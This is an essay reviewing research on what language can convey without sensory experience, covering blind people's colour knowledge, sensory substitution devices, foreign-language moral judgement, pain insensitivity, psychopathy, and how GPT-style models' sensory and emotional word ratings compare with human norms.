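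This objection weakens the argument from colour but doesn't explain the furry hippos, since speakers probably don't often mention a hippo's fur. Word patterns might still produce the same mistake, because "hippo" occurs in similar contexts to the names of other mammals, most of which have fur. Ostarek and colleagues add that people have to learn, probably through language, what kind of animal a hippo is before they can reason from it. They think that learning from descriptions and learning by inference depend on each other.

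The two explanations partly answer different questions. Lewis and colleagues show what information the patterns in language contain, while Bedny's group describes what a learner does with information. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would need cases where familiar word patterns suggest a different appearance for an object than the reasons behind its appearance do. The invented island doesn't quite provide such cases. Although "enly" was a new word, "gem" was familiar, so a learner could have carried over patterns from other gems.

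Suppose instead that researchers described a children's toy designed to be hard to see in undergrowth. The words "children" and "toy" usually occur near the names of bright colours, so a learner who relied on these associations should guess that the toy has many colours, while one who reasoned from its purpose should guess a few dull ones. The researchers could then change the purpose but keep nearly all the words, for example by making the toy easy to see in undergrowth, and check whether the answers changed.

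Hauptman and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea with real objects. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours helped one object do its job but were irrelevant or distracting for the other. A separate group of 20 sighted people rated how useful many colours would be to each object.

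Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, and by similar amounts. The usefulness ratings predicted the number of colours almost equally well for blind people (.82) and sighted people (.84). A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned colourful ones at home. Bedny's group would expect these results, but people also write about colourful fairy tale books and probably say little about colourful manuals. The experiment shows that purpose predicts the answers, but it can't rule out that some participants relied on associations that happen to go with purpose.

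### The same questions for people and models

Testing a language model is another way to find out what text contains. Hauptman and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They correlated each person's answers with the average answers of 40 of the sighted participants, and with GPT-4's answers. They then compared the groups' average answers on the difference in the number of colours within each pair, such as how many more a fairy tale book has than a manual. Because this second comparison used group averages rather than each person's answers, the two columns below are not directly comparable.

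| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | .72 | .86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | .59 | .51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | .50 | .60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | .50 | .23 (not significant) |

Across all the objects, GPT-4 matched people less well than blind and sighted people matched each other. Some of that gap may be statistical, because averaging the answers of 40 people smooths out individual quirks, while GPT-4's answers came from a single model. For example, its figure for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average, while sighted people gave the tape fewer colours than the average object.

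The differences within pairs are more interesting because the objects in a pair have similar shapes. On these differences, GPT-4's answers correlated with blind people's but not with sighted people's. Perhaps blind people and GPT-4 both relied on what language conveys about an object's use, while sighted people also remembered particular books and sweets. But blind people's answers also correlated .51 with sighted people's, so they reflected something about real objects that GPT-4's did not. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, none of these correlations is very precise. The one between GPT-4 and sighted people could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about .5.

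GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its answers. In explaining its answer about instruction manuals, it wrote that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text, although it had no experience of seeing them. People's explanations may also leave out what really led to their answers, but a sighted person who mentions the books at home has actually seen those books.

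It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 learned only from text. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used, gpt-4-0613, as text-only and say its training data was exclusively text. Other researchers treat GPT-4 as trained on images too. A version that accepts only text could still have learned from pictures during training, in which case its answers don't show what text alone can teach. The results within pairs give a slight reason to think pictures contributed little here, since a model that had learned about colourfulness from pictures should have resembled sighted people more than blind people.

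Large language models can do better than blind people at naming the colours of particular things. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, whereas half of the blind participants in the 2021 experiment did not call bananas yellow. A large model is trained on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, so that text is more likely to include the rare sentences that state an obvious colour. Smaller models sometimes answer "green" for bananas, apparently because writers mention the unusual colour more often. According to Hauptman and colleagues, blind people don't seem to make this kind of mistake, which is some evidence that they aren't simply repeating the most common phrase. It isn't clear whether a large model avoids the mistake by reasoning about bananas or by memorising more sentences about them.

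In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, another study from Bedny's group, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked blind and sighted adults, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge when a person could see or hear something. In the scenes they described, an observer might glance or stare at an object that was next to them, across the street or a block away. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4's answers also depended on size, distance and duration in much the same way as people's. GPT-4 may have learned from pictures as well as text, but that doubt doesn't apply to the older GPT-3.5, so this study is better evidence that text alone carries information about the limits of sight.

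Both models underestimated what people can perceive, possibly because people seldom write down what is obvious. Just as they rarely mention that elephants are grey, they rarely write that they could see a car across the street, but they do mention it when something was too far away to make out. Blind people hear much the same talk but don't make the same mistake, perhaps because they know from hearing how distance affects perception, or because they have often asked companions what they can see.

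*Statistical or Embodied?* (2025) compared how colour-seeing adults, colourblind adults, painters and a GPT model chose colours for abstract words such as "physics" and interpreted metaphors, both familiar (being "on red alert") and new ("a very pink party"). Colourblind and colour-seeing people chose very similar colours. GPT's choices were consistent from one occasion to the next but differed considerably from both groups'. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that GPT explained the pink party by saying that people associate pink with happiness, love and kindness, but had more trouble with a meeting that "made him burgundy" and with naming the opposite of green.

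Colourblind people can see, and most can tell many colours apart, so their similarity to other people could come from language or from the colour vision they have. It therefore doesn't show what language can do without sight. The painters are better evidence that experience matters, since they were more likely than any other group to understand new metaphors by drawing on bodily experience of colour. But people who choose to work with colour may have been unusually good with such comparisons before they took up painting.

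GPT's failures are also hard to interpret. Naming the opposite of green and explaining an unfamiliar metaphor take flexible reasoning as well as knowledge of colour, and newer models reason much better than the one in this study. To find out whether lack of sight caused the failures, researchers would need to compare models that reason equally well but differ in whether they have learned from images. They would also need to test people born blind on the same metaphors.

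## Recognising without feeling

Blind users can recognise what is in front of them with a sensory substitution device, but some hoped it would also let them enjoy the sights that sighted people talk about. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that experienced blind users of the TVSS could perceive faces and printed pictures, but were very disappointed by the experience. A Playboy centrefold carried no emotional message for them. Perceiving the face of a wife or girlfriend was unpleasant because it didn't convey the feeling they had expected.

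These users therefore did feel something, but they missed the attraction or affection that usually comes with recognising such a picture. Bach-y-Rita called the missing element "qualia". Philosophers use that word for what any experience is like, such as the look of red, but he was using it here mainly for affect. The two are separate, since a man might have something close to a visual experience of his wife's face and still be unmoved by it.

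The evidence consists of a few anecdotes. In *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*, Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues describe a longer account, published by Bach-y-Rita in 2002, in which two men looked at nude pictures. Neither account mentions any measurement of what the users felt, such as their heart rate.

Some anecdotes suggest the opposite. A blind infant using a device recognised a toy, smiled and reached for it, and a blind ten-year-old was enchanted by a flickering candle flame perceived through the TVSS. The 2002 account mentions an infant who smiled as its mother approached. These reports also come from very few people, and a baby's smile is hard to interpret. The infant with the toy may have smiled because it already loved the toy from handling it, or because it was pleased to find something.

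### Why users ducked

Some adults did react strongly to the TVSS in ways that suited what the camera showed. White and colleagues saw experienced blind users give "startled ducks of the head" when a sudden turn of the zoom lever magnified the image. Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory Substitution*, report from Bach-y-Rita's 1972 book that when the zoom changed without the user's knowledge, the user moved backwards and raised an arm as a shield. The vibrators were on the user's back, so this movement was towards the vibrations and away from the object that seemed to be approaching.

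Any sudden increase in vibration might startle someone, as a loud bang does, but a simple startle would not explain why the user shielded the front of the body. However, neither source reports how many people reacted or compares an expanding pattern with a shrinking one. In 1962, William Schiff and colleagues found that sighted monkeys shrank back from a shadow that expanded rapidly on a screen, but not from one that contracted. Researchers could test TVSS users in the same way.

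One hypothesis is that a spatial pattern can set off a defence reaction that people already have, while a face needs a shared history to stir feeling. Once a user experiences the pattern as an object in front of them, its rapid growth means that something is about to hit them, whatever it is. A wife's face moves a sighted husband partly because he has seen it over years of meals, arguments and jokes. A blind husband has shared the same years with his wife, but his feelings are attached to her voice and touch, because the pattern her face makes on his back was not part of those years.

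No experiment has tested this hypothesis, and the child with the candle doesn't fit it neatly. A small flickering flame is not an obvious threat, and the child had presumably never seen one. Perhaps some kinds of movement are pleasing without any prior experience of them.

### Explanations for the missing feeling

The simplest explanation is that the signal was too poor. The TVSS reduced a face to 400 on-or-off points, and even trained users of later devices have poor acuity. Bach-y-Rita said in Discover (1993) that taking a minute to recognise a face was fine in a laboratory, but that recognition in real life has to be instantaneous. Someone who needs a minute to piece a face together may recognise it too slowly to be moved by it.

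Knowing whose face it is also takes less detail than reading its expression. In *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution* (2022), Arbel, Heimler and Amedi taught nine experienced device users, all blind from birth, to recognise six cartoon faces with EyeMusic, which turns colours into instrument sounds. After about 12 hours of training, they named the right face 87% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Halfway through the training, when they could already name the faces two-thirds of the time, the researchers asked seven of them yes-or-no questions about the faces. They were right 93% of the time about large features such as hair and beards, but only 59% of the time about small ones such as eyes and glasses, compared with 50% for guessing. A TVSS user might similarly have recognised his wife by her outline and hair while missing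 the parts of her face that showed how she felt.

Sighted people could help test this explanation by viewing their own partners on a screen that shows only which vibrators are on. If they still felt affection, the coarse signal would not be enough to explain the blind users' disappointment.

Suarez and colleagues argue that a better signal might not help. They imagine a device that turns smells into pictures. By the figures they use, the nose takes in about one bit of information per second and the eyes about 40, so the picture need not lose any information. Yet they think a picture carrying all the information in the smell of a rose probably would not give the pleasure of smelling one. In *Can normal non-sensory feelings be generated through sensory substitution?*, Connolly, Acosta Navas and colleagues report that the psychologist Charles Spence raised a similar problem at a 2013 conference.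 They doubt that more training would solve it.

This is a thought experiment, and smell may be a special case because pleasure and disgust are so central to it. But Suarez and colleagues also give the real example of Capgras syndrome, in which people see a close relative's face clearly but feel no familiarity, and conclude that the relative is an impostor. So recognising a face isn't enough to produce the usual feeling, even with good eyesight. The poor signal in the TVSS may still have contributed to its users' lack of feeling.

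Bach-y-Rita attributed the missing emotion to lack of practice. He suggested that emotional content might develop with long use, and expected it to develop in people who used a device from infancy. The anecdotes about children fit this, but no one has followed such children to adulthood and measured what they feel.

Lenay and colleagues put more weight on users' isolation. In every report that they knew of, a single blind person used the device among sighted people who perceived the same things differently. They think the things we perceive acquire their value through a history shared with others, so the instructor and the learner should both use the device and explore things together. An infant who smiles at its approaching mother has had both practice and a mother who smiles back. To separate the effects of practice and shared experience, researchers could give two groups the same hours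 of training, one alone and one with partners who also used the device, and then compare how they felt about objects they had explored.

Suarez and colleagues make the more general claim that feeling does not follow from sensory content. They suggest designing a device to supply the feeling. A user who recognises a lilac and thinks it ought to be pleasant would tell the device, which would add a pleasant sound whenever the lilac appeared again. They acknowledge that the user might enjoy the sound and still feel nothing for the lilac. Their claim is compatible with explanations based on practice and shared history, because either might normally connect a sight with a feeling.

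People ducked in alarm at a growing blob presented through the same 400 points, which is some evidence that a poor signal wasn't the only problem with faces. But a growing blob is much easier to make out than a smile, so the signal may still have been part of the problem.

### A man who gained sight at 52

People who gain sight late in life have a much better signal than TVSS users, but they too lack a visual history. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) is a case study of S.B., an Englishman who lost his sight at ten months and received corneal grafts in December 1958 and January 1959, when he was 52. Within a few days he could see that the moon was a crescent, and within seven weeks he could name almost any object in a room and read the time from a large wall clock.

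Suarez and colleagues compare S.B. to the TVSS users, saying that he recognised facial expressions but they carried no emotional message for him. But in Gregory and Wallace's own account, he "made nothing of facial expressions" in hospital, and in London he told them that he couldn't understand facial expressions and recognised people by the colour of their clothes. On this account, S.B. didn't recognise expressions, so he isn't an example of recognising them without feeling anything.

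He did have feelings about other things he saw. In hospital he got up at six each morning to watch lorries and enjoyed identifying the different types. He liked bright colours and was fascinated by reflections. London's buildings bored him, but he took great interest in the pigeons in Trafalgar Square and liked to touch them while he watched them. He laughed when two giraffes looked down at him over the top of a cage. At the Science Museum he could say almost nothing about a lathe in a glass case and became agitated. When an attendant opened the case, S.B. ran his hands over the lathe with his eyes shut, stepped back, looked at it and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see."

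Several of these pleasures were connected to his life before the operation. He knew the sounds of lorries, had spent hours imagining the shape of cars while washing them, and had long been interested in tools. This supports the idea that people need some history with a thing before the sight of it can move them, and suggests that this history can come from touch or hearing. His fascination with reflections fits less well, because he could never have touched or heard one. Like the child with the candle, he also seems to have enjoyed movement for its own sake.

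Traffic terrified him, although he used to cross streets alone when he was blind. But when he looked down from a hospital window 30 or 40 feet up, he thought he could safely lower himself to the ground by his hands. The drop didn't alarm him because he had misjudged it. Perhaps a spatial pattern can trigger a defensive reaction only after the person has learned to judge distance from it. The TVSS users who ducked had many hours of practice, so they may have learned to do this.

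S.B.'s depression complicates his case as a test of what vision adds, because depression can dull anyone's pleasure in what they see. Six months after the first operation, Gregory and Wallace found him dispirited. He described the world as drab and sometimes didn't bother to turn on the light at night. His workmates teased him for being unable to read, and the skills he had been proud of as a blind man no longer seemed impressive. He died in August 1960. Gregory and Wallace note that many earlier patients had a similar crisis after gaining sight, including a woman in 1777 who complained that everything she saw caused her "a disagreeable emotion". Like the men who looked at their wives through the TVSS, she did not completely lack feeling.

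### Devices that convey emotion

Some recent devices are designed to let blind people know how others feel. In *Conveying facial expressions to blind and visually impaired persons*, Buimer, Bittner and colleagues (2018) tested a belt with six vibrators, one each for anger, disgust, joy, fear, surprise and sadness. A camera on the wearer's cap filmed the other person's face, software classified the expression, and the matching vibrator buzzed while the expression lasted. Ten people with impaired vision, some of whom could still see a little, tried to name the emotion in pictures and videos before and after about half an hour of training.

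| What the researchers presented | Correct without the belt | Correct with the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 14.2% | 82.5% |
| Silent videos | 18.3% | 69.2% |
| Videos with sound | 72.5% | 86.7% |

The belt helped a lot when the videos were silent. When they included sounds such as a person might make in anger or joy, participants could name most of the emotions without it. But the software recognised the emotion, and the wearer only had to remember which emotion each position on the belt stood for. The belt is therefore closer to a caption that reads "angry" than to the TVSS, whose users had to recognise the anger in the face themselves.

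*Do you see what i see?* describes another device, which conveys facial expressions by sound. Its seven blind and seven blindfolded users could perceive the expressions most of the time. People in both experiments identified emotions correctly, but that doesn't show that another person's sadness made them sad or made them want to help. Researchers could test this by measuring wearers' own emotional responses or observing what they do next.

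Blindness itself does not seem to explain the missing affect. In *Visual experience shapes bodily representation of emotion*, Lettieri, Calce and colleagues asked 20 early-blind, 20 late-blind and 20 sighted people to think of 30 emotions and mark on a mannequin where they felt each one. Blind people gave more weight to the mouth and hands, and sighted people to sensations inside the body. Only the sighted group's maps were organised by how pleasant and how intense the emotions were. But all three groups scored similarly on a questionnaire about difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. The study was exploratory, and although it shows a difference in how people locate emotions in the body, it does not show that blind people feel less.

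### Swearing and moral choices in a foreign language

Bach-y-Rita compared the TVSS users' experience to learning a language as an adult. Learners may know exactly what a swear word means and when people use it, yet feel little when they hear or say it. He thought people need long experience with both words and sensory signals, in the context of their cultural and emotional development, before either carries feeling.

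Harris, Ayçiçeği and Gleason (2003) tested part of this idea in *Taboo words and reprimands elicit greater autonomic reactivity in a first language than in a second language*. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly from emotion, in Turkish speakers who had learned English later. Taboo words produced a stronger response in Turkish than in English, as did reprimands adults use with children, such as "Shame on you!" The result for reprimands fits the appeal to shared history particularly well, because the participants had heard such reprimands in Turkish from people whose anger mattered to them.

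The difference may extend to moral choices. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) used two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the footbridge version, the only way to save them is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In an experiment, 725 native speakers of Spanish or English read the dilemmas in either their own language or the other, which they had learned as a foreign language.

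| Would sacrifice one person to save five | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 18% | 44% |
| Switch | 81% | 80% |

If people had misunderstood the foreign text or answered at random, their answers to the switch dilemma should have changed too. Costa and colleagues concluded that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone, so people give more weight to the number of lives saved.

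A foreign language might also make people think harder, since it slows them down. In *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017) compared dilemmas in which causing harm would bring about a greater good with others in which it would not. Someone who strongly objects to causing harm will refuse in both kinds, while someone who cares only about the total outcome will refuse only in the second. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate how strong each tendency was. If using a foreign language made people think harder, it should have strengthened their concern for outcomes. It did not, but it did weaken their objection to causing harm.

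Weaker emotion may not explain that result. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that both dilemmas caused people less distress in a foreign language, but their judgements changed only for the footbridge dilemma. The lower distress did not statistically explain the change. They proposed that a foreign language makes it harder to recall the rules people learned in their first one. Under either explanation, people understand every word of "push the man" but are less affected by something they learned alongside their native language.

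The foreign language effect is smaller and less regular than the first results suggested. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) combined many experiments in *The foreign language effect on decision-making* and found a small average effect on moral dilemmas. In *Moral judgement and foreign language effect*, Čavar and Tytus (2018) found no significant difference for Croatian speakers who were highly proficient in German and settled in a German-speaking country. Bach-y-Rita would have predicted this result for people who have long lived in a language, though failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

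Reading also supports his view that a learned code can come to evoke feeling. People have to learn what written marks mean, yet a letter from someone they love can make them cry. But readers use print for years, often to communicate with people who matter to them, whereas TVSS users spent a few dozen hours in a laboratory.

Foreign-language speakers know from experience what fear and guilt are like, and a foreign word may simply be worse at arousing those feelings. People who have never felt pain are therefore a harder test of what words can teach.

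### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They can usually feel touch, and they have emotions, but a burn or a broken bone doesn't hurt them. Locke would have expected them to have no idea of pain.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked 12 such patients to judge other people's pain. When the patients read descriptions of painful events, their ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally. They were also about as likely to infer pain from a person's face. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt without seeing or hearing the injured person's reaction, they gave lower and more varied ratings and reported less discomfort.

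The patients had therefore learned relational structure well from words. They could place injuries on a scale from mild to severe, presumably because they had heard people talk about injuries all their lives. They had more difficulty inferring pain from an injury without a word or a grimace to help. Blind people's knowledge of colour is similarly uneven, and is often better on how colours relate to each other than on the colours of particular things.

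Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, while the control group showed no such relation. This suggests that people who can't draw on memories of their own pain rely more on a general concern for others. They may imagine a different kind of distress, such as fear or grief, to understand what pain is like.

In *Can we share a pain we never felt?*, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron (2009) scanned the brains of 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 other people as they looked at pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to a person's own pain and to the sight of someone else's, responded normally in the patients. But these areas also respond to many other important or unpleasant things, so the scans don't show that the patients felt anything like pain.

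Knowing what should hurt protects people much less well than feeling pain does. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three related families in northern Pakistan. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in early childhood, and most had broken bones. The older ones had learned which events should hurt, and acted as if in pain after a football tackle. Another boy, whose case first drew the researchers' attention to the condition, put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

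The children who pretended to be hurt after a tackle knew when other people would be in pain, but that knowledge did not give them the reflex and urgency that make most people protect an injured leg. Someone without these can partly make up for it by checking for injuries and following rules about hot pans, but they still need a reason to care about being injured, which most people get from pain early in life. A text-trained model can learn the same facts about which events hurt, but it does not have the patients' other sources of distress or a body that can be injured.

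Danziger's patients could not feel pain but could still have plenty of concern for others. People with psychopathy can feel pain but may be indifferent to the pain they cause.

### Whether people with psychopathy know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and impulsive behaviour. Researchers usually assess it in prisoners with a checklist that a trained interviewer scores. The condition matters for moral philosophy because it might show that someone can know an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. Alternatively, people who don't care about victims may also fail to understand what makes the act wrong.

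James Blair's 1995 experiment seemed to support the second view. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, he compared ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without it on a test that most children pass. Children usually say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. They distinguish a convention, which an authority can change, from a moral rule. The offenders with psychopathy didn't make this distinction. Surprisingly, they said that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. They were also less likely to explain a wrong by mentioning the victim's welfare.

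Blair suggested that these men may have wanted to show that they had reformed. A person trying to impress the staff might call everything wrong, whether or not he could tell the difference.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half were not, so calling everything wrong would no longer help. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some of the component traits did, as did intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong, which is a more cautious claim than saying they have normal moral knowledge.

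In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) defended the stronger claim stated in the title. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 offenders without it and 35 healthy people. All three groups thought it less acceptable to harm someone through direct physical contact than at a distance, even when both acts saved more lives. The pattern of judgements did not differ significantly between the groups.

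The experiment had only 14 people in its main group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2012) did find a difference, with prisoners who had psychopathy and low anxiety more willing than other prisoners to approve direct harm for a greater good. *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy goes with slightly unusual moral judgements. A link this small is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with psychopathy are blind to morality, but it also counts against calling their judgement completely normal.

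The second half of Cima and colleagues' title also goes beyond their experiment, which measured what participants judged permissible, not how much they cared. The researchers inferred the lack of caring from what is known about psychopathy and from the crimes psychopaths commit. That inference is reasonable for the group, but crime alone doesn't establish a lack of caring, because people who care about others also commit crimes out of anger, addiction or fear.

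Even a perfect score on Aharoni and colleagues' test would leave open whether a prisoner who doesn't care about doing wrong is making moral judgements. He could sort the acts correctly by knowing which ones other people condemn, much as an atheist can know what counts as a sin. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this using a moral word in inverted commas. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motive not to do it. On their view, this prisoner knows only what people call "wrong". Others hold that he makes the same judgement as everyone else and lacks only the motive. Better tests could show whether he understands why people object to cruelty and can apply those reasons to new cases, but they could not settle this disagreement, which is about what should count as a moral judgement.

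## What text-trained models recover of the sensory world

People born blind can draw on their other senses as well as language. A text-trained model has no senses, so it is a stricter test of what language can convey. Researchers measure its success in three ways. The results can disagree even for the same model, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. For the word "lemon", they can ask the model to rate how strongly people experience lemons through taste. They can record its internal states and check whether "lemon" is closer to "lime" than to "bread". Or they can ask a question with a right answer, such as which of four fruits is the most sour.

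### Two tables and one correlation

Representational similarity analysis, the method used to compare blind and sighted people's brains, also works for ratings and for the internal states of models. Suppose a person and a model each judge how similar three colours are, from 0 to 1, with these invented results:

| Person | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Orange | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
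| Green | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

| Model | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Orange | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each table contains only three separate comparisons, because red is as similar to orange as orange is to red. Both the person and the model put red and orange first. The person puts orange and green second, but the model puts red and green second, perhaps because people often write about those two colours together. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

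ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The differences here are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

If the model had given red and green 0.4, the correlation would be 1, although the model would still rate every pair as more similar than the person does. The analysis tests only the pattern, not the exact values. Three colours are too few for a real test because they give only three pairs, and a random order would match perfectly one time in six. Fifty words give 1,225 pairs, so a perfect match by chance is far less likely.

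### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated how pleasant, concrete and easy to imagine words are, among other qualities. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through each of six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hand and arm.

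Xu and colleagues call the seven Glasgow scales they used non-sensorimotor because none of them concerns a particular sense or movement. They tested two models they describe as trained only on text (GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2) and two that had also learned from images (GPT-4 and Gemini). When the researchers used the original Lancaster question about the rater's own experience, the model responded that it had no body, so they asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

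The researchers first checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

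An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. GPT-3.5's median correlation was .64 on the non-sensorimotor scales and .35 on the sensory and motor scales together. GPT-4's were .77 and .57. On the motor scale for foot and leg actions, the correlation was .38 for GPT-3.5 and .58 for GPT-4.

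Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares words across several scales at once. A smell scale alone can't show that pasta is more like noodles than like roses, because all three have a strong smell. The similarities were calculated from the models' ratings, so this test also measures the models' answers, not their internal states. Averaged over the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but 0.21 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features.

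The result for motor features is the most consistent. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom write about the movements they make, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, but their study can't separate these explanations. The result for sensory features varies more between models. The small drop for the OpenAI pair is an average that includes GPT-4, so it doesn't show how well a model trained only on text does.

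### Emotional ratings

Three of the Glasgow scales concern emotion: valence (how good or bad), arousal (how exciting or calming) and dominance (how much in control the word makes someone feel). GPT-3.5 did about as well on them as GPT-4. The last column gives the correlation between the Glasgow ratings and an independent set of ratings from other people.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 and people | GPT-4 and people | Two groups of people |
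|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .90 | .93 | .93 |
| Dominance | .62 | .63 | .69 |
| Arousal | .64 | .64 | .62 |

The models score lower for dominance and arousal partly because people disagree about these ratings. The result for arousal is also less secure, because when Xu and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the independent collection, the correlation fell to .47 for GPT-3.5, .43 for GPT-4 and .15 for Gemini. The correlation for valence stayed high for the OpenAI models and Gemini but fell from .78 to .44 for PaLM 2.

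Text therefore contains plenty of information about which words people find pleasant or unpleasant. GPT-3.5 was also trained on human feedback, which could have added to what it learned from text. Xu and colleagues think the feedback made little difference, because developers penalise a model during feedback training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The scales are also very broad. None measures whether a word suggests fear, guilt or cruelty, so a model could rate "funeral" and "torture" as equally unpleasant and score well without distinguishing grief from wrongdoing. Since the questions were about how people respond, a correct answer shows knowledge of other people's feelings, much as a blind person can know how strongly others experience a butterfly by sight.

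### Whether images explain the difference

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to sight. In the 2023 version of the study, the correlation with people's ratings rose from .27 to .76 for sight and from .26 to .91 for how easy a thing is to imagine. In the published version, how strongly a scale was linked to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in improvement between the two Google models. This suggests that learning from images helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, including size.

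A comparison in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) helps with this problem. The researchers asked four OpenAI models to rate 3,611 of the Lancaster words. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini can process images, audio and video. The last column gives the average correlation between two groups of ten people.

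| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | .36 | .33 | .69 | .44 | .70 |
| Touch | −.10 | .38 | .70 | .60 | .76 |
| Taste | .39 | .40 | .47 | .48 | .47 |

GPT-4o-mini did no better than GPT-3.5 on sight, and GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4. Learning from more kinds of input was evidently not enough to make a model's ratings more like people's. Model size also seems to matter, although OpenAI has not disclosed enough about these models to be sure. The models' correlations should be judged against the correlation between the two groups of people, which for taste was no higher than GPT-4's .47.

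Lee and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 that Hauptman and colleagues describe as trained exclusively on text. If they are right, a model trained only on text matched people's ratings for sight about as well as people match each other. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that accepts only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. That result is also hard to explain if images were the main reason for GPT-4's advantage.

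A model can also give poor ratings even when it has the information to give better ones. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini (training it further) on people's ratings of 2,358 English words on the 11 Lancaster scales. They then compared the model's ratings of 1,572 other words with people's, using representational similarity analysis, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.192 to 0.724.

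They fine-tuned another copy on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses. Its correlation on the English words rose to 0.577. Its match on motor features also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345, although the fine-tuning data included no ratings of movement.

The training examples did not include the test words, so the model must have used information it already had about them. After training on a high taste rating for "apple", it could give "pear" a high rating too because it already represented the two words as similar. The low score before fine-tuning was therefore partly a failure to convert that information into the right numbers. But the improvement doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone, because the ratings used in fine-tuning came from people with bodies.

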